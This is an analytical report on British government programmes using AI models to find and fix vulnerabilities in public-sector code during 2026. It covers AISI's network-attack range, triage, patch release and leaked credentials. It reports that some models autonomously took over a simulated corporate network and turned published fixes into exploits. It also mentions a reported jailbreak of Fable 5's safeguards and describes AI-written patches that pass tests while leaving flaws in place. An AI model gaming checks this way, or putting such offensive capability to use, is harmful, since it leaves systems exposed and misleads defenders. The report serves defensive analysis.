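In early December, AISI published a result in which the choice of model determined the outcome. It had built a new simulated network, or range, called Zero Energy in consultation with the NCSC. The range imitates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview completed in April, and AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find.

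Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details AISI's tests of three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was about $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

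AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. AISI reported that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI tested them without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for an intruder. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate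 tests for an outside attacker and one who already has a foothold.

These conditions were favourable for GPT-5.6 Sol too, so they don't explain why it failed where the other two succeeded. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. This caution is reasonable, since AISI and the testing company Irregular had found earlier in 2026 that models succeed more often on cyber tasks when given larger token budgets. But for a defender, the gap between no successes and 11 out of 11 is hard to dismiss. The NCSC responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

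GC3 was writing about scanning code, while Zero Energy tests attacks on a running network, so the result doesn't directly contradict GC3. But it does mean that "the model matters less" is not a safe general rule about cyber security.

### Why attacks depend more on the model

The security company Forescout tested 50 models, including open-source models and some from criminal markets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. It gave them two basic tasks in finding vulnerabilities and asked them to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. Forescout reported that all the models completed the two basic tasks, but only half produced a simple exploit without help, and only two produced one in a more complex case. A year earlier, 55% of models had failed the basic vulnerability research and 93% had failed to develop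 an exploit.

Attacking might depend more on the model than scanning does, because a scan that misses some flaws is still useful, while a partly completed attack mostly isn't. Suppose a weaker model gets any single step right 90% of the time, and a stronger one 99%. If a project contains 32 separate flaws and each takes one step to find, the weaker model finds about 29 and the stronger about 32. An attack like the one in The Last Ones also has 32 steps, but the model has to complete all of them. If one failure ended the attempt, the weaker model would succeed about 3% of the time and the stronger about 72%. Real attackers can retry a failed step or find a way around it, so the true gap is smaller.

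Some flaws, however, take more than one step to find. To discover the government's GitHub workflow flaw, a model had to follow a comment through several stages and understand what each one did to the text. Searching for a flaw like that is more like carrying out an attack, because one wrong inference can end the search.

Irregular's tests suggest that for such searches the model matters a good deal. FrontierCyber, one of its test suites, gives models security objectives on real software and hardware and requires them to find previously unknown flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

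| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did at least twice as well as Sol at every level except the highest, where neither model solved anything. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, perhaps because the labels reflect what people find difficult or because there were few challenges at each level. On another Irregular suite, which tests complete attacks, average success rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. The improvement was about the same on the medium and hard FrontierCyber challenges, so Irregular's figures don't show that the choice of model matters more for attacks than for difficult searches.

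GC3's second lesson is therefore probably true of leaked keys, outdated components and missing checks that are fairly easy to spot, which may well make up most of what a department finds on its first search. It is less convincing for deep flaws that span many files. A sensible approach might be to use a cheap model for a first pass over everything the department owns, then check its most important services with the best model it can get, preferably alongside another company's model.

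Access restrictions may limit that choice. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra in its highest risk category for cyber security and gives only approved users the version that refuses fewer security requests, as Thesis9 explains. The ordinary version may refuse some of a department's security work.

### Triage

On the third lesson, GC3 wrote that the number of issues found matters less than "whether triage points limited resource where it matters". As evidence, it said that scoping and filtering had worked for the teams, but it gave no count of rejected candidates. An invented example shows why that count matters.

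Suppose an agent reports 1,000 candidate flaws, of which 100 are real, and a reviewer needs half an hour to check each one. Checking them all takes 500 hours, or five hours per real flaw. Now suppose a second model filters the list first, removing 80% of the 900 false candidates and keeping 90% of the 100 real ones. The reviewer then has 180 false candidates and 90 real ones to check. Those 270 take 135 hours, or an hour and a half per real flaw, but the filter has also discarded ten real flaws.

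The filter loses ten real flaws, but few security teams can spare the 500 hours needed to review the whole unfiltered list. With the filter, a reviewer finds 90 real flaws in 135 hours. If they instead picked candidates at random from the unfiltered list, they would read 270 in the same time and find about 27 real flaws.

The hours saved don't show whether a filter is any good. If a worse filter kept only 60 of the real flaws and removed the same number of false candidates, the reviewer would finish in 120 hours, and the search would look more efficient. The department would have to check some of the rejected candidates to notice the difference. If the reviewer read a random tenth of them, they would expect to find about one real flaw with the better filter and four with the worse one. This would take about 37 hours and give only a rough answer. But it may be worth doing at least once, and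 the department should keep the rejected list either way so it can run a stronger model over it later.

GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried filtering on a large scale in a pilot called Codename MDASH. They narrowed thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the process. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model did the initial scan, and GitHub's security lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out how to fix it. They spent an average of about two days on each project before sending anything to the maintainers.

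The projects included ImageMagick, a program for processing images, and Netty, which other software uses to communicate over networks. An ImageMagick maintainer said it usually took 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. If the raw findings numbered 3,000, reading them all at half an hour each would have taken one person 40 working weeks. Reading 99 takes about 50 to 100 hours, shared among six projects.

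The short list doesn't prove that the filtering was accurate, since a filter that discarded real flaws would also produce a short list. The maintainers' response is better evidence that the reports Microsoft did send were good. They had fixed more than half of the flaws by 15 November, and presumably wouldn't have fixed problems they thought were imaginary.

Some projects have had to cope with unfiltered reports. cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying people for reporting vulnerabilities. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, hoped this would discourage people from sending AI-written junk, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The project also switched from HackerOne, a website for submitting reports, to GitHub and email. These worked less well, so it returned to HackerOne a month later, but it did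 not bring back the payments.

A department searching its own code has more control than cURL did. It can narrow or stop the search, whereas a public project can't stop strangers from running models on its code. The department's problem is more likely to come from its own hackathons, where a team can fill a service's work queue with findings in an afternoon. The developers who have to read those findings may not have attended.

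### From a report to a released fix

GC3's last lesson was that findings "still had to enter the patch pipeline", where people prioritise, write and review fixes. The hackathons are weak evidence for this, because departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses by 12 June and GC3 published no repair times.

In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws by 15 November but had included only 14 of those fixes in an official release, 商傳媒 reported. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time.

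Microsoft researchers also used MDASH on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. They sent 59 reports to the kernel's developers, who had accepted 38 fixes when *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) was written. Thirty-three of the flaws received numbers in the public CVE list. The researchers also built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

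These rates, 56% in the pilot and 64% for Linux, are far higher than the rate Anthropic gave in May, which was 75 patches for 530 reports, or about 14%. The MDASH pilot's reports came with a checked fix, which probably helped. But Anthropic wrote to many more projects and counted patches early in the disclosure period, so the proposed fixes shouldn't get all the credit.

Firefox shows why the last stage, release, matters. Mozilla, which makes the browser, worked with Anthropic's red team to find weaknesses in it and published an account in March 2026. Meserole cited the work as evidence that AI agents can identify new vulnerabilities. Firefox's code is public, however, so a fix can be visible before users receive the update containing it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports what an attacker could do in the meantime. GLM-5.3,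 a model that anyone can download, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from a victim.

Attacks on unpatched browser flaws used to cost much more. A commentary published on Wired-Gov, a public-sector news service, put the market price of an exploit for a previously unknown browser flaw at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. Buyers of those exploits also pay for secrecy, so the prices aren't strictly comparable. But a Firefox user has no patch against either kind of attack until the update arrives.

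A government web service is quicker to fix than Firefox. A Firefox update has to reach millions of computers, while the permit team can correct its own server minutes after a colleague approves the change. But if the team publishes the correction on GitHub on Monday and waits for Thursday's scheduled release, attackers could use the published code to find the flaw while the live service still has it. For serious flaws, it would be safer to prepare the fix in private and publish the code once the live service is running it.

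### Patches written by AI

AI could speed up repairs by writing the patches too. In 2024, during a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, an AI-based system found and patched a flaw in the database program SQLite without human help. Meserole told Congress that agents could increasingly generate and test patches. GC3 was more cautious, saying only that AI "shows promise" in this area.

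In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities in real software. In some runs the model had a single attempt. In others it could revise its patch after an automatic check, or explore the code freely. The researchers also varied the instructions, including how accurate and complete they were.

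The researchers counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate by that standard. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Sometimes they also changed the application's behaviour in subtle ways. Before starting, the researchers had expected the models to fail or add new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time, and the results were worse.

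The permit service shows how a patch can pass its tests without fixing the flaw. Suppose a model adds a login check to the page for downloading the register. The test requests that page without logging in, receives an error, and passes. But a printable version of the register, at another address, still shows the same records without requiring a login. The finding is removed from the department's list even though the data is still exposed.

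Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated repair systems were more likely to change a program's behaviour, add vulnerabilities or hide existing ones than to fix the known flaw. This conclusion may be too pessimistic for government code, because they chose six unusually hard flaws and many hackathon findings presumably needed much simpler corrections. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. But even with better models, someone still needs to check that a patch covers every route to the data, and the service's own developers are usually the people who know those routes.

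By late 2026, AI could draft many patches, but the careful projects still had people check them. The MDASH researchers validated each problem and its proposed fix before a maintainer saw either. Mierczuk and colleagues recommended tightly constrained tools and oversight by engineers who know the codebase. Drafting patches with AI saves some writing time, but much of the work of review and release remains.

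### When to start a search

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, a separate body from the UK's NCSC, published *Frontier AI* (2026) six days after the GC3 case study. *Frontier AI* advises that an organisation can benefit from finding vulnerabilities with AI only if it can manage them. It should be able to filter out false positives, decide which of the remaining findings matter most, and fix root causes and whole classes of weakness. For the permit service, the last of these might mean automatically requiring a staff login on every administration page, so that developers don't have to remember to add the check to each new one.

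New Zealand's NCSC also advised organisations to limit what the AI can do and access. Ideally, the AI should work only in a test or development environment, isolated from other systems, and under an account with no more permissions than it needs. The NCSC also advised organisations to check their legal obligations, because a commercial AI service may send their source code to the supplier. It recommended that people who know security or the system guide the search and validate its results.

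This is close to what GC3 learned, and to the UK NCSC's advice in May to decide the purpose of a search before starting it. But waiting until every process works could leave serious flaws in place for years. The departments least able to fix flaws may also have the most of them, and attackers can search their public code whether or not the departments are ready.

A department in that position could begin with one important service and a limit of perhaps 20 findings. It would soon learn how many were real and how long its developers took to release the fixes. If they cleared the list in two weeks, the department could search another service. If half the findings were still open after three months, it would do better to spend its money on developers than on more tokens.

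## June to December 2026: from nine organisations to 18 departments

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) ended its case study with plans for a second phase that would add more departments, more models and closed-source code. Four months later the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), reported in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, that two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. In between, the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's newest models for 18 days, starting the evening GC3 published the case study.

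### Sending private code to a model provider

In the first phase anyone could already read the code, so it hardly mattered if a model provider kept a copy. Departments keep some other code private because it enforces rules that work only while they are secret. If the parking-permit service flags anyone who registers more than three cars at one address, for example, a fraudster who reads the code will know to register only three. Other code may be private only because nobody prepared it for publication, so it is more likely to contain passwords and internal addresses that a pre-publication check would have removed.

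Model providers' contracts often forbid them to train on business customers' data, but they may still keep it for a while to check for misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions that the company required customer data from its model Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that this policy had "real costs" with customers. If a department had used Fable 5 on its fraud rules, Anthropic would have kept those rules for 30 days unless the department could negotiate different terms.

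The design that started with scanners has an advantage here because Gitleaks and the other scanners can run on a department's own computers. A team can find and cancel the passwords in a private repository before any file goes to a supplier, whereas a model that does the whole search has to read the passwords to find them.

Using a test version without real data, as AISI did for its own platform, protects a service's users but still exposes any secret in the code itself, such as the three-car rule. For such code, running a downloadable model on the department's own computers is probably safest.

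GC3 did not describe the extra review that private code would need, name the suppliers or say where they would process the code.

### The US order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and described it as the most powerful model it had made generally available, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026) by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic's most advanced model was Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) by Bristows, another British law firm.

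Three days after the release, at 5:21pm in Washington and 10:21pm in London, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department of the kind used to tell an individual company that it needs an export licence. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented for the US to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

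To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying that researchers at Amazon had reported the method.

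This is very close to what nine British public bodies had just spent a month doing. Anthropic similarly argued in its defence that the method had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, that other models such as GPT-5.5 could find them too, and that defenders used this ability every day. The company obviously wanted its product back on sale, and the US government may have known more than it disclosed. But the case illustrates a difficulty with such safeguards. A thief with a stolen copy of the permit service's code and a developer who maintains it would type much the same request, so a model that refuses the thief may well refuse the developer.

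The US government lifted its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to selected partners. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that it lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after a review. Anthropic said it would bring Fable back gradually. It could release Mythos 5 to US organisations, but still had to work with the government on access for other Project Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. British defenders may therefore have waited longer than 18 days for the stronger model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban had covered cyber defenders in partner countries.

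The order probably had little effect on the search of government code. The first phase had already finished, and in June GC3 still described the second as yet to start. Teams could have begun the second phase with GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model, which would also have worked with the five Claude Skills. Any team that had planned to use Fable or Mythos in June would have lost a few weeks, but the government has not reported any delay.

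### Dependence on American suppliers

Losing a model for 18 days is a nuisance for a search with no fixed deadline, but it would be much worse for a department using the model to trace an intruder. The government has an interest in that use too, since Narayan said the pilots had also helped organisations detect advanced cyber threats.

*Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sir Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, and that a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance". That account relies on an unnamed source. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister confirmed only that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation.

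Peers also asked about dependence on American companies more generally. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of the debate, gives the government's answer. The minister said that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release. She cited £1.6 billion of investment in "sovereign" AI, made up of £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for AI hardware. Asked what sovereignty meant, she said it was about "building leverage over key parts of the value chain", not only about controlling models. In other words, Britain would make things that other countries could not do without, such as new kinds of chip.

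Lord Tarassenko advises the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. He proposed a more direct approach, in which the institute would lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister agreed to take the idea to her department.

Neither answer would have been much help to a team that lost its model on a Friday night. Leverage over chips might discourage the US government from issuing another order, but it wouldn't keep a search running while an order was in force. A British model would, but one that cost millions would probably be well behind the best American models.

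The government could reduce the risk to its code searches more cheaply by making its pipelines work with several models. GC3 found that many models perform comparably at scanning code, which is encouraging, at least for routine flaws. But a second American supplier protects a department only if the first company fails or withdraws its product, not if the US government restricts both. Processing the code in a British data centre would not help either, because the June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

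A model with downloadable weights is a better fallback, because nobody can switch off a copy on the government's own computers. But many of the strongest such models are Chinese, and Lord Tarassenko said Britain should not rely on those "for obvious reasons". The objection is weaker if a department runs the model on an isolated machine, because no code is sent to China, although the model might still miss certain flaws, by design or by accident. That risk may be acceptable for a spare model whose results people check.

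AISI's specialists advise the teams searching the code, and they can give better advice about models they have tested, but their access to new models turned out to be uncertain. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) says the *Financial Times* reported in September that Anthropic had not offered the institute its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe argued that AISI's early access had always depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials now suspected, of the US government. A month later Narayan said that ministers had been working with the developers and the US government to "retain access", and that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, though he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

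### The October statement

The written statement of 12 October (HCWS357) gave the programme's figures as two pilots, 18 participating departments, 548 code repositories and 1,352 vulnerabilities. It also announced an "urgent extension" of what the government now called its frontier AI hardening programme. Hardening means making systems more difficult to attack.

On average, there were about 2.5 vulnerabilities per repository, 75 vulnerabilities per department and 30 repositories per department. One department in the first phase had hundreds of services, so it may account for a large share of the 548 repositories, and several others may have had only a few searched.

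If the 1,352 findings include the 407 from the first phase, the second phase found 945. The sources imply that they do, since the Cabinet Office linked its announcement about the two pilots to the June case study, but none of them states it. It is also unclear whether "two pilots" means the two phases of the code search, or the code search and a separate trial of threat detection.

Narayan called all 1,352 "vulnerabilities" and said the pilots had helped to "find and address" them. If the total includes the first phase, at least some of these were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had guarded against. "Address" could also mean anything from correcting the code to deciding that a minor flaw can wait. On 1 December a spokesperson for the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) claimed more narrowly that departments had dealt with all the critical weaknesses.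 Chapman, who reported the statement, added that the government had found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings. GC3 had made both claims about the 407 in June, and even for the larger total they are easier to accept than a claim that departments had fixed everything.

In October Narayan told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector, according to *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026). If he was talking about the same pilots, about 37% of the 1,352 weaknesses were new to the departments. That would fall between the two invented breakdowns of the first phase, in which 24% and 67% of the findings were both real and new. He may have been describing other work, though, and 500 is presumably a rounded number.

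The statement is more urgent in tone than the programme's own officials had been in the spring. Michael Brunton-Spall, a deputy director of the Government Cyber Unit, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He said that such models accelerated existing methods of attack and were not a sudden change in capability, according to the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). He was about to write to government leaders advising them to concentrate on basic security. That advice still made sense in October, but by then the unit had seen what the models found in the government's own code, and AISI was testing a stronger generation of models.

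### Open code compared with closed code

Narayan's statement doesn't give the number of closed-source repositories among the 548, or confirm that the second phase covered any closed code. The second phase could have provided the first real evidence on whether developers take more care with code that outsiders can read, a question from the dispute over NHS England's repositories. If they do, closed repositories should have more flaws than public ones of a similar size and age.

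The published totals aren't enough to settle this. If the total includes the 407 findings and the second phase searched none of the first phase's repositories again, the comparison depends on how many repositories the first phase searched. With 100, the first phase would have found about 4.1 weaknesses per repository and the second about 2.1, which would make the newer code look better. With 300, the figures would be about 1.4 and 3.8, and the newer code would look much worse. Even the real numbers would need careful interpretation, since the second phase was meant to use additional models, and stronger models would find more weaknesses in the same code.

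By early December, the government had also not published the names of the 18 departments, the dates of the second phase, the models used in it or the amount spent on tokens. The spending figure would help other public bodies, because closed code may cost more to search. An agent has more to read and fewer clues to how the code works when a system is old and badly documented, and each supplier's terms need to be reviewed, a step mostly avoided in the first phase.

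### Project Dromos and the money

On 1 December the programme became national news. The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) presented the total as newly revealed, although it had been on Parliament's website for seven weeks. Chapman wrote the next day that the initiative was "known as Project Dromos". Neither the June case study nor the October statement uses that name, so searching for it will not turn up either official document.

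The coverage also highlighted a flaw that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed government digital service. Chapman wrote that its technical details were undisclosed. It is very probably the GitHub workflow flaw that GC3 had described in June, rather than a second discovery.

The Government Cyber Unit led both pilots. It moved to DCMS in the summer, which is why DCMS answered the press in December, although the October statement came from the Cabinet Office.

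Chapman reported that the government had allocated an additional £24 million to the extension. Narayan's statement had announced the extension without giving a sum. A much larger set of cyber-defence announcements came between the two, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October ahead of the Budget. It is easy to confuse the various sums:

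| Sum | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than £210 million | The Government Cyber Unit | DSIT, January |
| £60 million | The National Cyber Shield, including a £25 million challenge fund | HM Treasury, October |
| £70 million | The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | HM Treasury, October |
| £120 million | AISI's testing and research | HM Treasury, October |
| £24 million | Extending the search of government systems | Chapman, December |

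HM Treasury's list of AI security measures has no £24 million item for the hardening programme. The money may be part of one of the larger sums, or the government may have allocated it separately. The £25 million challenge fund is a different measure, for British AI and cyber security innovators rather than departments.

The National Cyber Shield also began separately. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, had earlier proposed it to defend the whole country and asked AI companies to help the government build it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. The NERV Centre is closer to the hackathons because it will use AI tools to find vulnerabilities, but it will search critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The two projects total £130 million. Stan noted that HM Treasury did not say when the tools would be in use or how far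 they would act without human oversight.

If the £24 million figure is right, the programme has changed in nature as well as size. The sum is more than 1,800 times what the first phase spent on tokens, so it could hardly all go on models. At the £500 a day assumed earlier for staff, it would pay for 48,000 working days, or roughly 220 people for a year. That would be enough to help departments check findings and release fixes, which are the slow parts of the work. Chapman didn't say how the government would divide the money or how many years it would cover.

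The government will still depend on American models under the October package. The package included a new laboratory for defence against biological threats, which will receive up to £200 million in credits for AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, and Narayan said in HM Treasury's announcement that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

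## October to December 2026: an outside scan and attacks on public bodies

In November 2026 the public learned that Chris Nesbitt-Smith, an outside researcher from the security company ControlPlane, had searched the government's published code much as the hackathon teams had. He used Anthropic's Claude Opus and Sonnet models to examine code from 33 public sector organisations. His findings included a working key to the Planning Inspectorate's documents. In October, the government had taken 32 websites offline because of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. In late November attackers targeted the Department for Work and Pensions.

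### ControlPlane's search

Nesbitt-Smith searched 349 codebases and found problems in two-thirds of them, or about 233, according to Kobie's summary of a *WIRED* report. In *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*, Lojo (2026) reported more than 100 serious flaws. The count of serious flaws is more useful to a department than the two-thirds figure, because a "problem" could be anything from an outdated component to a page with no login check. If there were only slightly more than 100 serious flaws, fewer than half of the 233 codebases had one.

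ControlPlane sells security services, so alarming results are good for its business. But it tested at least one of the flaws, and it doesn't seem hostile to open code. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the company published a blog post disagreeing with predictions of "the end of safe software". It argued that open source was resilient and that security basics mattered more than ever.

The scan's results are roughly in line with the government's own. By October the government had reported an average of about 2.5 weaknesses per repository, while ControlPlane found no problems in a third of repositories. These figures are compatible because weaknesses cluster, so a neglected repository may have twenty and a well-kept one none. If weaknesses were scattered at random, an average of 2.5 would leave only about 8% of repositories with none.

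Someone scanning an organisation's code from outside usually can't see safeguards such as a gateway's settings, and testing a suspected flaw on the live service might expose real people's data. Some of the problems in the 233 codebases may therefore have been false positives, or weaknesses that the organisations had already guarded against.

### The Planning Inspectorate's credential

The Planning Inspectorate decides planning appeals in England and examines proposals for large projects such as power lines. It published code on GitHub without removing a credential for Microsoft Entra ID, the service that controls who can sign in to an organisation's Microsoft systems. The credential was publicly visible for 18 months.

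Programs, as well as people, sign in to such systems. Suppose the parking-permit service saves a copy of each appeal letter in the council's document store. The council registers the service with Entra ID and gives it a secret, which works like a password. The service sends the secret to Microsoft and gets back an access token, a temporary pass that it sends each time it saves a letter. Microsoft doesn't send a code to anyone's phone, because no person is signing in. Someone who copies the secret can therefore usually get a token from their own computer.

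ControlPlane confirmed that the credential still worked by successfully requesting one access token from Microsoft. ControlPlane wrote that the credential gave access to every SharePoint site collection in the Inspectorate's part of Microsoft's cloud. SharePoint is Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents, and a site collection is a group of sites, such as those of one team. An organisation like the Inspectorate might well keep unpublished decisions there, and a developer could profit from reading one early.

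The leak was so serious partly because the credential gave access to so much. Microsoft lets an administrator restrict a program to chosen sites, and a leaked credential for one folder of published maps would hardly matter. Because the severity depends on the program's permissions, it is difficult to rate such a leak from the code alone. Gitleaks might report a string of characters in a settings file, but the permissions are in Entra ID, where a scanner or an agent reading the repository cannot check them. A busy reviewer could easily mistake the string for an old test password and ignore it.

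An expiry date would have helped too. If the Inspectorate had made its secrets expire after six months, the leaked one would have been useless for at least the last 12 of the 18 months, even if nobody had noticed the leak.

### How common such leaks are

Developers worldwide make this mistake. Truffle Security found 543,699 credentials that still worked in more than 224 million public GitHub repositories, according to Linuxiac's *Over Half a Million Credentials Leaked on GitHub Remain Active* (2026). Some had been public for over 16 years.

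That is about one working credential for every 412 repositories. At that rate, ControlPlane would expect to find 0.85 in its 349 codebases, so one leak would be about average. Kobie describes an array of exposed credentials, which suggests that public bodies did worse than that. The comparison is loose because many of the 224 million repositories are probably exercises and abandoned projects that never needed a password.

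GitHub's push protection feature checks code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it recognises a secret. GitHub turned it on by default for public repositories in early 2024, so it was probably available when the Inspectorate published its credential. The feature recognises only certain kinds of secret, and developers can override it. Arghire (2026) reported in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* that roughly 200,000 of the credentials appeared after push protection became the default.

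GDS and DSIT had reminded public bodies in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* that government policy forbade this. A scan of the repository's full history could have found a credential that earlier checks had missed.

Both sides of the dispute over NHS England's closed repositories could cite this case. Kimmich and John wrote that there was no evidence the closures had removed any meaningful advantage for attackers, but here public code gave every reader a working key. A private repository, though, would also have hidden the key from ControlPlane, and every contractor with access could still have read it.

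### Two other leaks

Organisations can do a lot to limit the damage by reacting quickly. The Ministry of Justice's *Multiple secrets leaked to public* (2025) logs how its engineers dealt with a leak on 23 July 2025. They first cancelled a leaked GitHub access token, then confirmed that GitHub rejected it. By 18:33 they had destroyed a database and an account connected with the leak and begun checking the records for unexpected use of the token. They deleted the secrets from the repository's history at 19:08 and declared the incident over at 20:45.

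The order of these steps matters because GitHub's support staff didn't remove the last traces from the website until 12:34 the next day, more than 17 hours after the engineers had cleaned the history. If the engineers had cleaned the history first and left the token working overnight, anyone with a link to the old version could have used it.

The US cyber security agency, CISA, reacted more slowly to a larger leak in 2026. *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (Krebs, 2026) describes how a contractor put 844 megabytes of the agency's data in a public repository called "Private CISA". One file contained administrator credentials for three government cloud servers, and another listed usernames and passwords for dozens of internal systems. The repository was public for almost six months.

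The security company GitGuardian noticed it and on 15 May asked Krebs, a journalist, to help alert the agency. CISA acknowledged his message quickly but took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys and many of the other secrets. It blamed the delay on the complexity of its systems and their connections to partners. Changing a key can break every program that uses it, so an organisation that doesn't know which programs those are must either leave the key active or risk a failure.

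CISA also admitted that it needed to handle warnings from outsiders better. Outsiders are already reading the code that public bodies publish, so the reporting route that GDS and DSIT ask for may be the cheapest protection available to those bodies.

### What the scan says about the hackathons

The Planning Inspectorate's credential and the critical weaknesses that the hackathon teams themselves found are clear counterexamples to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's (GC3's) claim that published code had passed "extensive prepublication scrutiny". A check before publication may also miss later changes. If the permit team reviews its repository carefully in January and a developer adds a password in March, the password can be public within seconds.

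GC3's decision to send public code to model providers with little further review still looks mostly sound, because sending Anthropic a credential that is already on a public website exposes it to only one more reader. But the teams should have expected live secrets in public code and searched for them first, as the team with the four scanners did.

Gitleaks, one of those scanners, has a rule for a common kind of Entra ID secret, so it would probably have flagged the Inspectorate's credential if it was of that kind. Lojo's advice to security teams after the scan also covers gaps in access control, such as the permit page that shows one resident another's record. The AI agents in all three hackathon designs could look for such gaps. At least one department used Claude during the hackathons, so ControlPlane doesn't appear to have had an advantage in models.

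If the credential was still public shortly before the news in November, it had been there since about May 2025, roughly a year before the hackathons. A team that scanned that repository in spring 2026 should therefore have found it.

But perhaps no team scanned it. Outsiders can't tell without a list of the repositories the government searched, and the two searches may hardly have overlapped. If the public sector has 5,000 public repositories and both searches chose theirs at random, about 38 of the 548 that the government had searched by October would also be among ControlPlane's 349. The overlap would be larger if both searches favoured important services.

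GC3 could settle the question privately by comparing ControlPlane's results with its own records. For each serious flaw, the comparison would have one of these outcomes:

| Government search | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Did not cover the repository | The programme hadn't got that far |
| Covered it but did not report the flaw | The tools missed it, or a developer added it later |
| Reported the flaw and left it unfixed | Repairs were slow, or the department accepted the risk |
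| Reported the flaw and dismissed it | A reviewer made a mistake, or ControlPlane did |

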